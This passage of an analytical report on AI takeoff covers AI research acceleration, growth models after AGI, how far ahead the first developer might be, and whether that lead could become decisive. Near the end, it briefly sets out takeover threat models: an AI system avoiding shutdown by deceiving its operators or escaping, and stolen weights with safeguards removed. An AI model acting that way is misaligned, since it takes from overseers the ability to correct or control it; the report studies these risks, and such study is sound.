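That is much more pessimistic than the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, whose figure of 9% would need to rise by only about two-thirds. Most of the difference could come from the productivity gain. If Cunningham and colleagues' other assumptions are kept, Naam's range corresponds to total research effort rising by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6 over the 16 index points. That is low but not absurd, since the workers METR surveyed reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and their labour is only one part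 of research effort.

Naam also argued that there was no sign of acceleration, and this argument has held up least well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that it works only for models the public can use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he accepts that public models alone could show a single step up at Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. Anthropic's newer internal models don't fit that pattern, and adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. He notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

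Naam also objects that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace, and may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Cotra agrees with much of this, since the tenfold estimate assumes that ideas get harder to find. They disagree about whether AI's help will grow faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. METR's finding that training compute did not cause the speed-up supports Cotra's view, but resources could still limit progress if growth in the supply of chips slows. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

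Naam also argues that real research is harder than the tests suggest. OpenAI's agents, for example, had a 75% failure rate on inference code, and METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could speed up sharply in this narrow area while the abilities that matter to the rest of the economy improve more slowly. Companies might then have an intelligence explosion in programming and mathematics with little effect on world output. The reply is that the narrow area keeps growing. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in about seven months, and a system built only to do well on tests could still discover a general learning method that works elsewhere.

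The side that thinks the loop is too weak to sustain itself expects Anthropic's pace to level off in the next year or two, even as its models improve and its researchers rely on them more. The side that thinks the loop is close to the threshold or above it expects the pace to keep rising over that period while the company's staff and computing power grow no faster than usual.

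## Estimating how fast output could grow after AGI

An explosion in software research could leave most of the economy largely unchanged. Output also includes food, houses, steel and hospital care, and a system can count as AGI without being able to do physical work. Whether growth would be explosive therefore depends on how quickly AGI could increase the supply of physical goods and services. It is much easier to see how growth could reach 30% a year than how it could reach 3000%.

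### When machines can replace workers

The standard growth model contains this relationship:

Growth rate of capital = share of output invested × (output / capital) − depreciation rate

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that the economy invests 20% of its output and has capital (buildings, machines and other equipment) worth 2.5 years of output. They also assume that 5% of that capital wears out each year (depreciation). Capital then grows by 0.2/2.5 − 0.05, or 3% a year.

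Companies can't speed up growth for long by buying more machines, because the number of workers hardly changes. A second excavator adds little without a second driver. With typical figures, doubling capital while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 23%, an example of what economists call diminishing returns. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, doubling the number of machines would double output, and machines could go on producing more machines until land, energy or raw materials ran short.

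Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculated when this process would push growth above 30% a year, even if technology never improved. Suppose that an AI able to do one average worker's job costs *p* dollars in computing and electricity, and that the economy invests a share *s* of its output. Growth exceeds 30% if:

*p* ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

They put *p* at about $15,000, based on the price of chips and an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. The economy would then have to invest about 20% of its output, which Western countries have often done.

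But the $15,000 covers only the AI, not a robot body. If each replacement also needed a $50,000 robot, then by the same formula the economy would have to invest 56% of its output. Growth of 3000% would be much harder to reach. By this report's own extension of the formula, if the economy invests 20% of its output, the AI and any robot together would have to cost less than about $500 for each worker they replace.

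### Growth that keeps accelerating

In that model, growth settles at a constant rate. The growth rate can keep rising if the economy also spends part of its output on research, because better technology makes every machine more productive. Erdil and Besiroglu use an equation in which the yearly increase in output, *dY/dt*, is proportional to *Y*^*c*. Doubling all inputs to production and research multiplies output by 2^*c*. If *c* is above 1, output more than doubles, and growth speeds up until output becomes infinite at a finite date. If people can copy machines without losing productivity, *c* is about 1.32, so doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2.5.

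The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that ideas are getting harder to find, with US research productivity halving every 13 years. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure already reflects this because it comes from the same research. In their model, doubling research effort adds little by itself, but that little is enough for explosive growth when the number of machines can also grow freely.

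The same feedback may explain why growth sped up over thousands of years. When most people lived near subsistence, extra output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This link weakened around 1900, when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it, because companies could spend extra output on more AI workers. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu argues that acceleration of this size is "perhaps actually something of a historical norm", and that poorer countries catching up with richer ones have often grown at double-digit rates.

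The historical evidence is weaker than this suggests. Countries that were catching up could copy technology that already existed. A rise in growth from 3% to 30% is tenfold, like a rise from 0.3% to 3%, but it adds 27 percentage points rather than 2.7. Erdil and Besiroglu also acknowledge a debate about how well models of gradual acceleration fit the distant past and how reliable the data are. The researcher Ben Garfinkel contributed to that debate in 2020. If the record consists of a few separate transitions, each with its own causes, it provides no formula for predicting the next one.

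Even if the formula is right, it doesn't support the growth claim. With a *c* of 1.32, growth takes about 11 years to rise from 30% to 3000% (an original calculation). A four-year doubling finishes before the first one-year doubling begins, and this holds for any *c* up to 3. So the model predicts a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, even though output eventually becomes infinite. For growth to jump, AI would have to start replacing workers so suddenly that the economy began partway up the curve.

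Hanson's 2001 model comes closer to a jump. As Erdil and Besiroglu describe it, AI is so expensive at first that companies use it only where it has the largest advantage over people. As it gets cheaper, it eventually does most jobs. Output growth rises from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computing capacity improves, which Hanson put at 40%. Output would then double about every two years, a huge change, but it would never double within a single year.

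Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance that, by 2100, widespread automation will occur and be followed by growth above 30%. They warn against putting much confidence in this estimate because it applies growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. In 2021, Davidson gave a probability of 30%, assuming people develop sufficiently advanced AI.

### How fast factories could copy themselves

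At 3000% growth a year, the whole stock of factories, robots and power plants doubles about every 74 days. The table gives original calculations of what various growth rates would require, assuming that the economy invests 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital a year, that a factory takes two years to build, and that a solar panel takes one year to generate the energy used to make it.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Total capital, measured in output | Factories under construction for each one operating | Share of solar energy that goes into making more panels |
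|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 2.5 years' worth | 0.06 | 3% |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 8 months' worth | 0.7 | 26% |
| 100% | 1 year | 3 months' worth | 3 | 69% |
| 3000% | 74 days | 3 weeks' worth | 960 | 343% |

At 30% growth, these requirements are demanding but possible to imagine. At 3000%, the economy would have to produce goods worth its entire stock of buildings and machines every three weeks, and making new panels would take more than three times as much energy as the existing ones generate. The economy could invest more than 20% of its output, but even if it invested everything, its capital could be worth only about 15 weeks of output.

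Better technology could relax some of these limits. If building a factory took two months instead of two years, the number under construction at any time could be smaller than the number operating. Solar panels would have to generate the energy used to make them in less than 106 days, even if all of that energy went into making more panels. Copying at this speed is physically possible, since duckweed can double within days, but no existing industry comes close.

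Robot production is growing at a much more ordinary pace. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that it doubles about every three years on average, or grows 26% a year. Manufacturers could raise the output of humanoid robots about thirtyfold, to 500,000 a year, before they ran short of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately. At 500,000 a year, it would take 330 years to build one for each of the 165 million people in the US labour force. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise, but output can't grow much faster than it does now until new factories open.

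AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. That would solve the shortage of robot operators but not the shortage of robots. In the meantime, AI could tell inexperienced workers how to wire a building or repair a machine. Forethought estimated that fully automated factories using today's physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. Output would then grow by around 100% a year, well above 30%, but each doubling would take five times as long as the growth claim requires.

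Getting from a year to 74 days would require new physical technology, which takes time to test. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated researchers choosing which hypotheses to test from a large set, most of them useless. More intelligent researchers choose better, but a test takes the same time for everyone. In one comparison, a superintelligence picks the best available hypothesis 90% of the time and an ordinary researcher does so 10% of the time, while both otherwise choose at random. The superintelligence can then be at most nine times as fast. A researcher who always chose perfectly needed 9.4 units of time to finish when each test took one unit, and 902 when each test took 100.

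The simulation can't show that experiments will hold AI back in practice, because Luuk assumed that testing time is fixed. The limit of nine also comes from the choice of 90% and 10%. A real superintelligence might design quicker tests, run thousands at once or replace many of them with computer models.

Some tests, though, have to be done in sequence. Suppose a new manufacturing process needs five six-month trials, each depending on the result of the one before. That takes two and a half years, however clever the designer is. In that time, an economy growing at 30% a year would almost double. One growing at 3000% a year would grow more than 5,000-fold, and would have to do so using only processes that were ready at the start.

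### Weak links

Even if AI and robots get past these physical limits in most industries, the remaining tasks could hold back growth in total output. Charles Jones calls such tasks weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive. People still had to decide what to calculate, even as computers became very good at calculation.

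The long record of steady growth also supports Jones's view. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises the published essay's point that US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year even as electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet arrived. These inventions may have been necessary to maintain that pace.

Jones and Tonetti put a number on the idea. If AI makes a share *a* of the economy's tasks effectively free, output is multiplied by:

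(1 / (1 − *a*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ is again the elasticity of substitution, but between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, so doing more of one task barely makes up for doing less of another. Software is about 2% of the US economy, and making all software free would raise output by less than 2%. Making all cognitive work free, which they treat as a third of the economy, would raise output by only 18%.

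That result depends on the formula's unstated assumption that people whose jobs AI takes over do no other work. If the people and equipment behind cognitive work all moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, those tasks would have 50% more resources, and the total gain would be about 78% instead of 18%. Accountants would need time to retrain as electricians, so the actual gain would probably fall between these figures, and closer to 18% in the first few years.

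The next table, also an original calculation, applies the formula with and without this movement. It shows the share of the economy that AI would have to make free to raise output by 30%, and to multiply it by 31, which is equivalent to 3000% growth in a year.

| σ | Do freed resources move to other tasks? | Share needed for a 30% rise | Share needed for a 31-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | 46% | 99.97% |
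| 0.3 | Yes | 17% | 91% |
| 0.5 | No | 23% | 97% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 12% | 82% |

These are one-off gains and leave out the extra machines that a richer economy would build, but they show how different the two growth rates are. AI could raise output by 30% while people still did most of the work. For a 31-fold rise, AI and robots would have to do almost all work, including nursing, plumbing and construction, at almost no cost.

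Jones and Tonetti also simulated growth, assuming that AI speeds up the research that leads to further automation. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In that case, growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks.

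The numbers come from a preliminary draft, and one of the main inputs is shaky. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks companies had automated in each period, an approach they call a "heroic measurement." More fundamentally, past automation may be a poor guide to AGI. Earlier machines automated one kind of task at a time, which always left plenty of work that only people could do. A system that can learn nearly any intellectual job could remove many weak links at once.

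*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the gap between economists' and AI optimists' forecasts largely to how seriously economists take these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. Businesses can also find ways around a weak link. For example, customers started banking on their phones, so banks never had to make their tellers a hundred times faster.

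Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in its model can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks, and can exceed 30% when AI has automated roughly 50% to 70%. Epoch AI was surprised that the effects appeared so early. The results are hard to reconcile with Jones and Tonetti's unless companies automate very quickly and invest heavily as they do so. Speed alone makes a large difference, since a one-off gain of 78% adds about 21% a year if spread over three years but less than 3% a year if spread over twenty.

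### Forecasts for the next fifteen years

Moll and Imas apply the sceptical argument to forecasts from people in the AI industry, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could bring growth of 10% to 15% a year. They think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They recommend asking how rich people will be at the end of the period before choosing a growth rate. An economy growing at 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, which would already be remarkable. At 16.6%, it grows tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30.

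They accept that standard growth theory allows an explosion, but argue that it would require five assumptions to hold together:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates, and not mainly on goods that are scarce or services they want from a person.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
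- AI automates research and so makes technology advance explosively.

The assumptions about automation and spending are the strongest part of the case. Together they amount to the problem of weak links, and they could easily fail even if AGI exists. It is less clear whether enough people would buy the output, because companies could buy much of it themselves to build more factories if they expected an eventual profit.

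Double-digit growth doesn't require the research assumption. Erdil and Besiroglu get 30% growth with no technological progress. Korinek and colleagues modelled three scenarios for the Anthropic Institute, in which US growth in the year to January 2030 is 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4%. In the extreme scenario, AI affects 30% of all tasks in the economy and more than doubles productivity in them, but its effect on the discovery of new ideas adds less than 1% to output.

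These scenarios are not forecasts, and the paper gives them no probabilities. They leave out advances in robotics, and the model can't produce a runaway feedback between research and automation, so growth could be higher if either happened. But most of the 15.4% comes from AI rapidly taking over existing office work. Once AI had taken over the office work it could do, growth would probably slow unless robots started doing the physical work. Charles Jones is also an author of this paper, but his model with Tonetti gives growth of only about 6% for 2030, even in its faster case. Most of the difference comes from how quickly each paper assumes AI will spread.

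Other economists lean towards the low end. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a survey in which economists and AI experts expected growth of only 3.5% in 2050, even if AI advances extremely fast by 2030.

Moll has bet on the sceptical view. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll wins if US output per person never rises by 15% within a year before the end of 2033. To exclude recoveries from recessions, the bet compares each quarter's figure with the highest level recorded at least a year earlier. Moll staked $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, and three other people made bets on the same terms, bringing the total to $240,000 against $60,000.

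The odds break even at a probability of 20%, so the bet favors MacAskill's side if the true chance is higher and Moll's side if it is lower. The people involved need not believe the chance is exactly 20%. If AGI arrives after 2033, or only a year or two before, the result will provide little evidence about growth after AGI. Moll would win even if growth reached 12%, which almost every economist would regard as extraordinary.

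### Whether growth would stop at 30%

Growth could settle near 30% a year if machines did nearly all the work but took a few years to reproduce themselves, and if better technology didn't shorten that time much. Hanson's 40% is a steady rate of this kind. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a collection of economic predictions, reports another, from a 2024 paper by Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In their model, AI automates everything within 20 years and growth rises to 18% a year, enough to double output in about four years. If some important tasks still needed people, growth might reach 30% for a year or two during rapid automation and then fall back.

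Growth would rise past 30% if each generation of factories could build the next one faster. AI would have to shorten construction, find substitutes for scarce parts and replace most slow experiments with simulation. Governments would also have to permit building on an enormous scale. Even then, growth takes about 11 years to rise from 30% to 3000% in the accelerating model above. AGI could shorten that considerably, but for growth to skip the rates in between, AGI would have to improve mines, power plants, factories and robots at nearly the same time.

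Something like the growth claim would most plausibly come true if people lifted restrictions after years of unused potential had built up, a route Christiano conceded for AI research. If regulators or cautious managers kept capable AI out of most physical industries while companies accumulated chips and robots, output could jump when they relented. But a jump to several times today's output is much easier to explain than sustained growth of 3000%, because once the spare capacity is in use, further growth has to wait for new construction.

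Slow growth wouldn't necessarily make AGI less dangerous. Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make the harms come sooner, since someone who wants to damage an economy only has to break one link. An AI that was superhuman at programming could help a criminal attack the financial system long before it had raised output much.

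## Estimating how far ahead the first builder would be

Whether the first AGI would bring a decisive advantage depends on its builder's lead, which is how many months pass before the next developer reaches the same ability. A lead of one week would be worth little. In late 2026 the top American companies are at most a few months apart, and the best Chinese models are roughly six months behind the best American ones. These figures cover only the models that outsiders can test, and the lead could change substantially before anyone builds AGI.

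### Measuring a lead in months

The most careful public measurements concern open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) so anyone can download and run them. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the open model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The time since that date, the lag, averaged four months.

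The estimated lag between open and closed models depends on what counts as catching up. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, so a model that was probably worse could still qualify. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have a higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

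Dividing the gap in points by the rate of progress gives a third estimate. According to Epoch AI, open models were eight points behind on average, and the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes the gap about seven months. The same models are therefore four, six or seven months behind, depending on the method.

The choice of test also matters, because developers can tune their models to questions they have already seen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored 91% on a public set of science questions, the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but 42% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, where Opus scored 61%. The contrast arises partly because the science questions have become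 too easy to separate good models. But *How far behind are open models?*, which used data from 17 tests, found a similar pattern, with open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

### The gaps in late 2026

At the end of May 2026, OpenAI's best public model scored 159 on Epoch AI's index, Google's and Anthropic's scored about 156 or 157, and Meta's scored 155. At a rate of 14 points a year, that four-point range is less than four months of progress, and the margins of error are wider than the gaps. In early November, Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6 Astra by five points, but only for days, until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Epoch AI found roughly level with Fable. A company can appear to lead by months only because its rival's next model is not out yet.

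China's position is more disputed. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Then in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5, which was about a month old, in tests of building website interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model this strong until early 2027. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

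K3 did worse in broader comparisons. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published. A joint assessment by the UK's AISI and CAISI (2026) found K3 significantly weaker than the newest models at cybersecurity. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that K3 was at least four months behind overall, and probably six. The cybersecurity gap remained in October, when Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index but only matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

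| Comparison | Ability | Date | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models behind closed | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Open models behind closed | Assembling furniture from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open models behind closed | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| China's DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the best models | General | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
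| China's GLM-5.2 behind OpenAI's GPT-5.2, its nearest match | General | June 2026 | About 6 months | CAISI |

The rows overlap more than they seem to, since most of the best open models are now Chinese.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the gap, because the leading companies do not always release their best models. Those unreleased models matter most for takeoff, since a company can use them for its own research long before anyone else can buy them.

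Some evidence comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not offer to the general public. CAISI tested whether models could turn known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, the best public model tested, and 21% for GLM-5.2. But GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on CAISI's other security test, so a model withheld from the public may not be ahead at everything.

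If each company keeps a new model to itself for some time before release, a rough correction is:

True lead = public lead + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose the American company's public lead over the Chinese company is six months. If the American company waits three months before releasing a model and the Chinese company waits one, the true lead is eight months. If those delays are swapped, it is four. American companies' public models are often within a month or two of each other, so a small difference in delay could reverse their apparent order.

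AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, and in June Anthropic released Fable 5, which has the same underlying cybersecurity abilities. That suggests a delay of at least two months before such abilities reach the public. Governments can lengthen the delay. Fortune reports that the US government temporarily placed export controls on both models and at first told OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to selected partners. Rules like these can make the gap between publicly available models shrink while American research is pulling further ahead.

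### What shrinks a lead

Published research becomes available to every developer at once. OpenAI, for example, built its GPT models on the transformer, which Google had published. Employees who leave a company also take unpublished knowledge with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and five years later its models were as good as OpenAI's.

Developers can also train on a rival's outputs, which is called distillation. They send many questions to the stronger model and train their own to give similar answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce good answers, but it copies only what appears in the stronger model's answers. Mowshowitz thinks K3 is "somewhat distilled" and that Moonshot is further behind in the initial training on huge amounts of text than in the later stages that distillation helps with. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by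 a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain K3's weakness at writing attacks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* disputes that distillation is the main reason Chinese companies keep up. Nobody can distill a model they can't use, so if Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, American companies could widen their lead by keeping their best models private. Secrecy would help them much less if Chinese researchers are making most of the advances themselves.

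A rival could close the gap most abruptly by stealing the model's weights. It would immediately have the same model, including any ability to do AI research, and could remove the model's safeguards. The original developer would still have its staff, its unfinished projects and perhaps more chips, so it might pull ahead again. But if AI was already doing most of the research, the rival would also have gained much of the developer's research capacity.

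### What widens a lead

A company that keeps its discoveries secret can build on them while its rivals search for the same ideas. But if it also keeps its products private, it loses sales, and a competitor that sells its products may end up with more money for research. Large companies can also hold rivals back, for example by lobbying for regulations that make it harder to enter the market.

Chips matter more as AI takes over research, because a company with twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers and more experiments. American export controls are meant to limit China's supply of chips. But in January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company working under those controls, appeared to match leading American models by using its chips more efficiently.

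If AI does the research, its effect on the lead depends on whether the follower gets the same boost. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, or seven points on Epoch AI's index, and its rate of progress suddenly doubles from 14 to 28 points a year. If the follower speeds up in the same way on reaching the same ability, the gap grows to 14 points but remains six months. If the follower stays at 14 points a year, it is 21 points behind after a year and needs another 18 months to reach the level the leader has by then. (These are original calculations.) Mowshowitz makes a similar point about K3, writing that the gap is fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now."

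*Decisive Economic Advantage* models a leader and a follower to find when a lead grows instead of eroding. The lead can grow because better AI speeds up AI research, widespread use produces data that improves the models, or AI income pays for more chips. The paper tests 4,000 combinations of assumptions. In 40% to 60% of them, depending on the length of the initial lead and how quickly capital can adjust, the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's and the gap is still growing. Faster AI research plays a part in 96% of those cases. Data from use is almost never enough by itself to produce such a gap.

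Those percentages depend on which combinations the model included, so they are not probabilities. The model also leaves out alliances and third countries. The timing is more informative. When AI research drove the divergence, a hundredfold gap took a median of about ten years to open, and three years in the quickest cases. In most of these runs a follower would have years to respond, but an early response worked much better than a strong, late one.

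### Kokotajlo's argument about soft takeoff

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a modest lead could become decisive even in a soft takeoff, by which he meant something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a 30-year technological lead had plausibly been enough for world domination during and after the Industrial Revolution. If the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up, the lead needed in a soft takeoff would be between four months and three years. Leads of that length are fairly common, and he thought a company had a reasonable chance of keeping one for a few years by hoarding its discoveries.

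Kokotajlo argued that no country conquered the world during the Industrial Revolution because rivals had decades to copy the leader's advances and an entire economy to copy them from. An AI company, by contrast, would have to guard its secrets for only a few years, or even months.

He withdrew the argument in January 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Developers that make all their own discoveries are like two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second is still three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research that everyone can use, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. They go much faster, but the distance between them grows only slightly, so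 the gap in seconds shrinks.

Suppose the leader has 36 secret ideas and a rival would need a month to rediscover each one, which gives the leader a three-year lead. If everyone starts making discoveries ten times as fast but the leader still has only 36 secret ideas, the lead falls to 3.6 months. To keep a three-year lead, the leader would need 360 secret ideas. Kokotajlo had assumed that three years would be enough at the faster pace, because 30 years had been enough before. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead at that pace was almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

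The correction greatly weakens the argument when a company produces a small share of the world's progress, but it matters less if research is concentrated. Kokotajlo thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a company to gain a decisive advantage. Leaks and spying also may not speed up as much as research, since people still have to change jobs or break into computers, and the leader's hoard would then grow. Christiano accepted that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company gaining control of its government, not fighting it.

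The premise that a 30-year technological lead would give a decisive advantage is also doubtful. No European colonial power conquered the whole world, despite a large technological advantage. And a lead in technology depends on trade, fuel and suppliers that the leader may not control.

Recent measurements give the corrected version mixed support. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap shrank even though AI was improving quickly, which fits Kokotajlo's wind analogy. But Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap rose slightly, from an average of three months before October 2025 to four in early 2026. AISI also cautioned that its result did not show whether open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview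 and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

### What a six-month lead is worth

How much a lead matters depends on how fast everything is growing. If two economies follow the same path and one is *L* months ahead, then at a steady growth rate *g* the leader's output exceeds the follower's by a factor of:

(1 + *g*)^(*L*/12)

If output grows 3% a year, a leader who is six months ahead produces 1.5% more than the follower. At 30% growth the leader produces 14% more, and at 3000% it produces 5.6 times as much. If the growth rate is still rising, this ratio keeps rising too, even though the lead remains six months.

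This assumes the follower never speeds up by copying. If copying lets it reach any level within two months of the leader, the lead falls to two months, however long it was at the start. The next table shows how much more the leader then produces than the follower.

| Annual growth | Six-month lead, no copying | Copying cuts the lead to two months | Copying cuts the lead to two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
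| 3% | 1.5% more | 0.5% more | 0.1% more |
| 30% | 14% more | 4.5% more | 1% more |
| 3000% | 5.6 times as much | 1.8 times as much | 14% more |

At 3000% annual growth, two weeks bring as much growth as six months at 30%. A follower could get stolen designs or weights that quickly, but would still have to build the factories and robots to use them.

Copying might instead help the follower grow somewhat faster than the leader. If the follower's continuous growth rate is 20% higher, it makes up a six-month lead in two and a half years, however fast the leader is growing. If the leader's economy grows at 3% a year, it expands by only 8% in that time, and the delay hardly matters. At 3000% a year, it expands more than 5,000-fold before the follower catches up.

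Uncertainty about the length of the lead matters more when growth is faster. In Epoch AI's data, open models are four, six or seven months behind, depending on the method. At 30% annual growth, those leads would give the leader between 9% and 17% more output. At 3000%, they would give it between 3.1 and 7.4 times as much.

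## Judging whether a lead would become decisive

A leader may be unable to dominate its nearest rival even if it produces several times as much. To have a decisive advantage, it must be able to prevail over rivals who resist and may have nuclear weapons.

### Bostrom's conditions

Bostrom described two steps from a lead to lasting control. A project first has to gain a decisive strategic advantage, then use it to suppress its competitors and form what he called a singleton, a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level." *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his full definition, which also requires the agency to be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world government as well as a tyranny.

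A project could take the first step without taking the second. Bostrom listed several reasons why a human organisation might hold back. People who already have plenty may not risk losing it for a chance to have everything. They may follow moral rules against conquest, or doubt that the attempt would succeed. Members may also distrust one another, since whoever commands the takeover could turn on the rest. Conquest is also expensive and kills people.

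He thought these considerations would restrain an AI much less. An AI might have a goal that it can always pursue further with more resources, and copies that share this goal would have little reason to distrust one another.

The likely obstacles therefore depend on who holds the advantage:

| Holder | What it starts with | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A company | The best models and the people who understand them | It has no army, and a government can cut off its electricity, freeze its accounts or seize its data centres |
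| A state | Armed forces, territory and legal power over companies | It needs officials and soldiers to carry out its orders, and other states will resist |
| The AI system itself | Its abilities and perhaps many copies | It owns nothing, and its operators can shut it down unless it deceives them or escapes |

A company would probably have to gain influence over a government, as Kokotajlo imagined, or become so useful that officials stopped trying to control it. A state has more direct means, but Amadori and colleagues note that even a state that won an AI race might not remain internally stable.

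People who expect a state to dominate and people who expect AI to take over largely agree about how quickly AI will advance and how powerful it will become. They disagree mainly about whether its operators can keep control of it. If they can't, the claim that the builder would gain a decisive advantage is strictly false, but everyone is still in danger.

### Defeating nuclear deterrents

A country that can destroy its attacker's cities is very hard to conquer, even if its technology is decades out of date. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would probably overcome this deterrent. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers. Millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage the weapons before anyone launched them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

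Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributed this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He thought a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive if superintelligence compressed a century of progress into less than a decade, and that a few months might be enough if an intelligence explosion were rapid.

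This argument is much weaker for leads as short as today's. If military technology advances ten times as fast as usual, a six-month lead is worth five years of ordinary progress. For that lead to be worth 20 to 30 years, technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times as fast as usual. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the war is weak evidence about whether a technological lead would overcome them.

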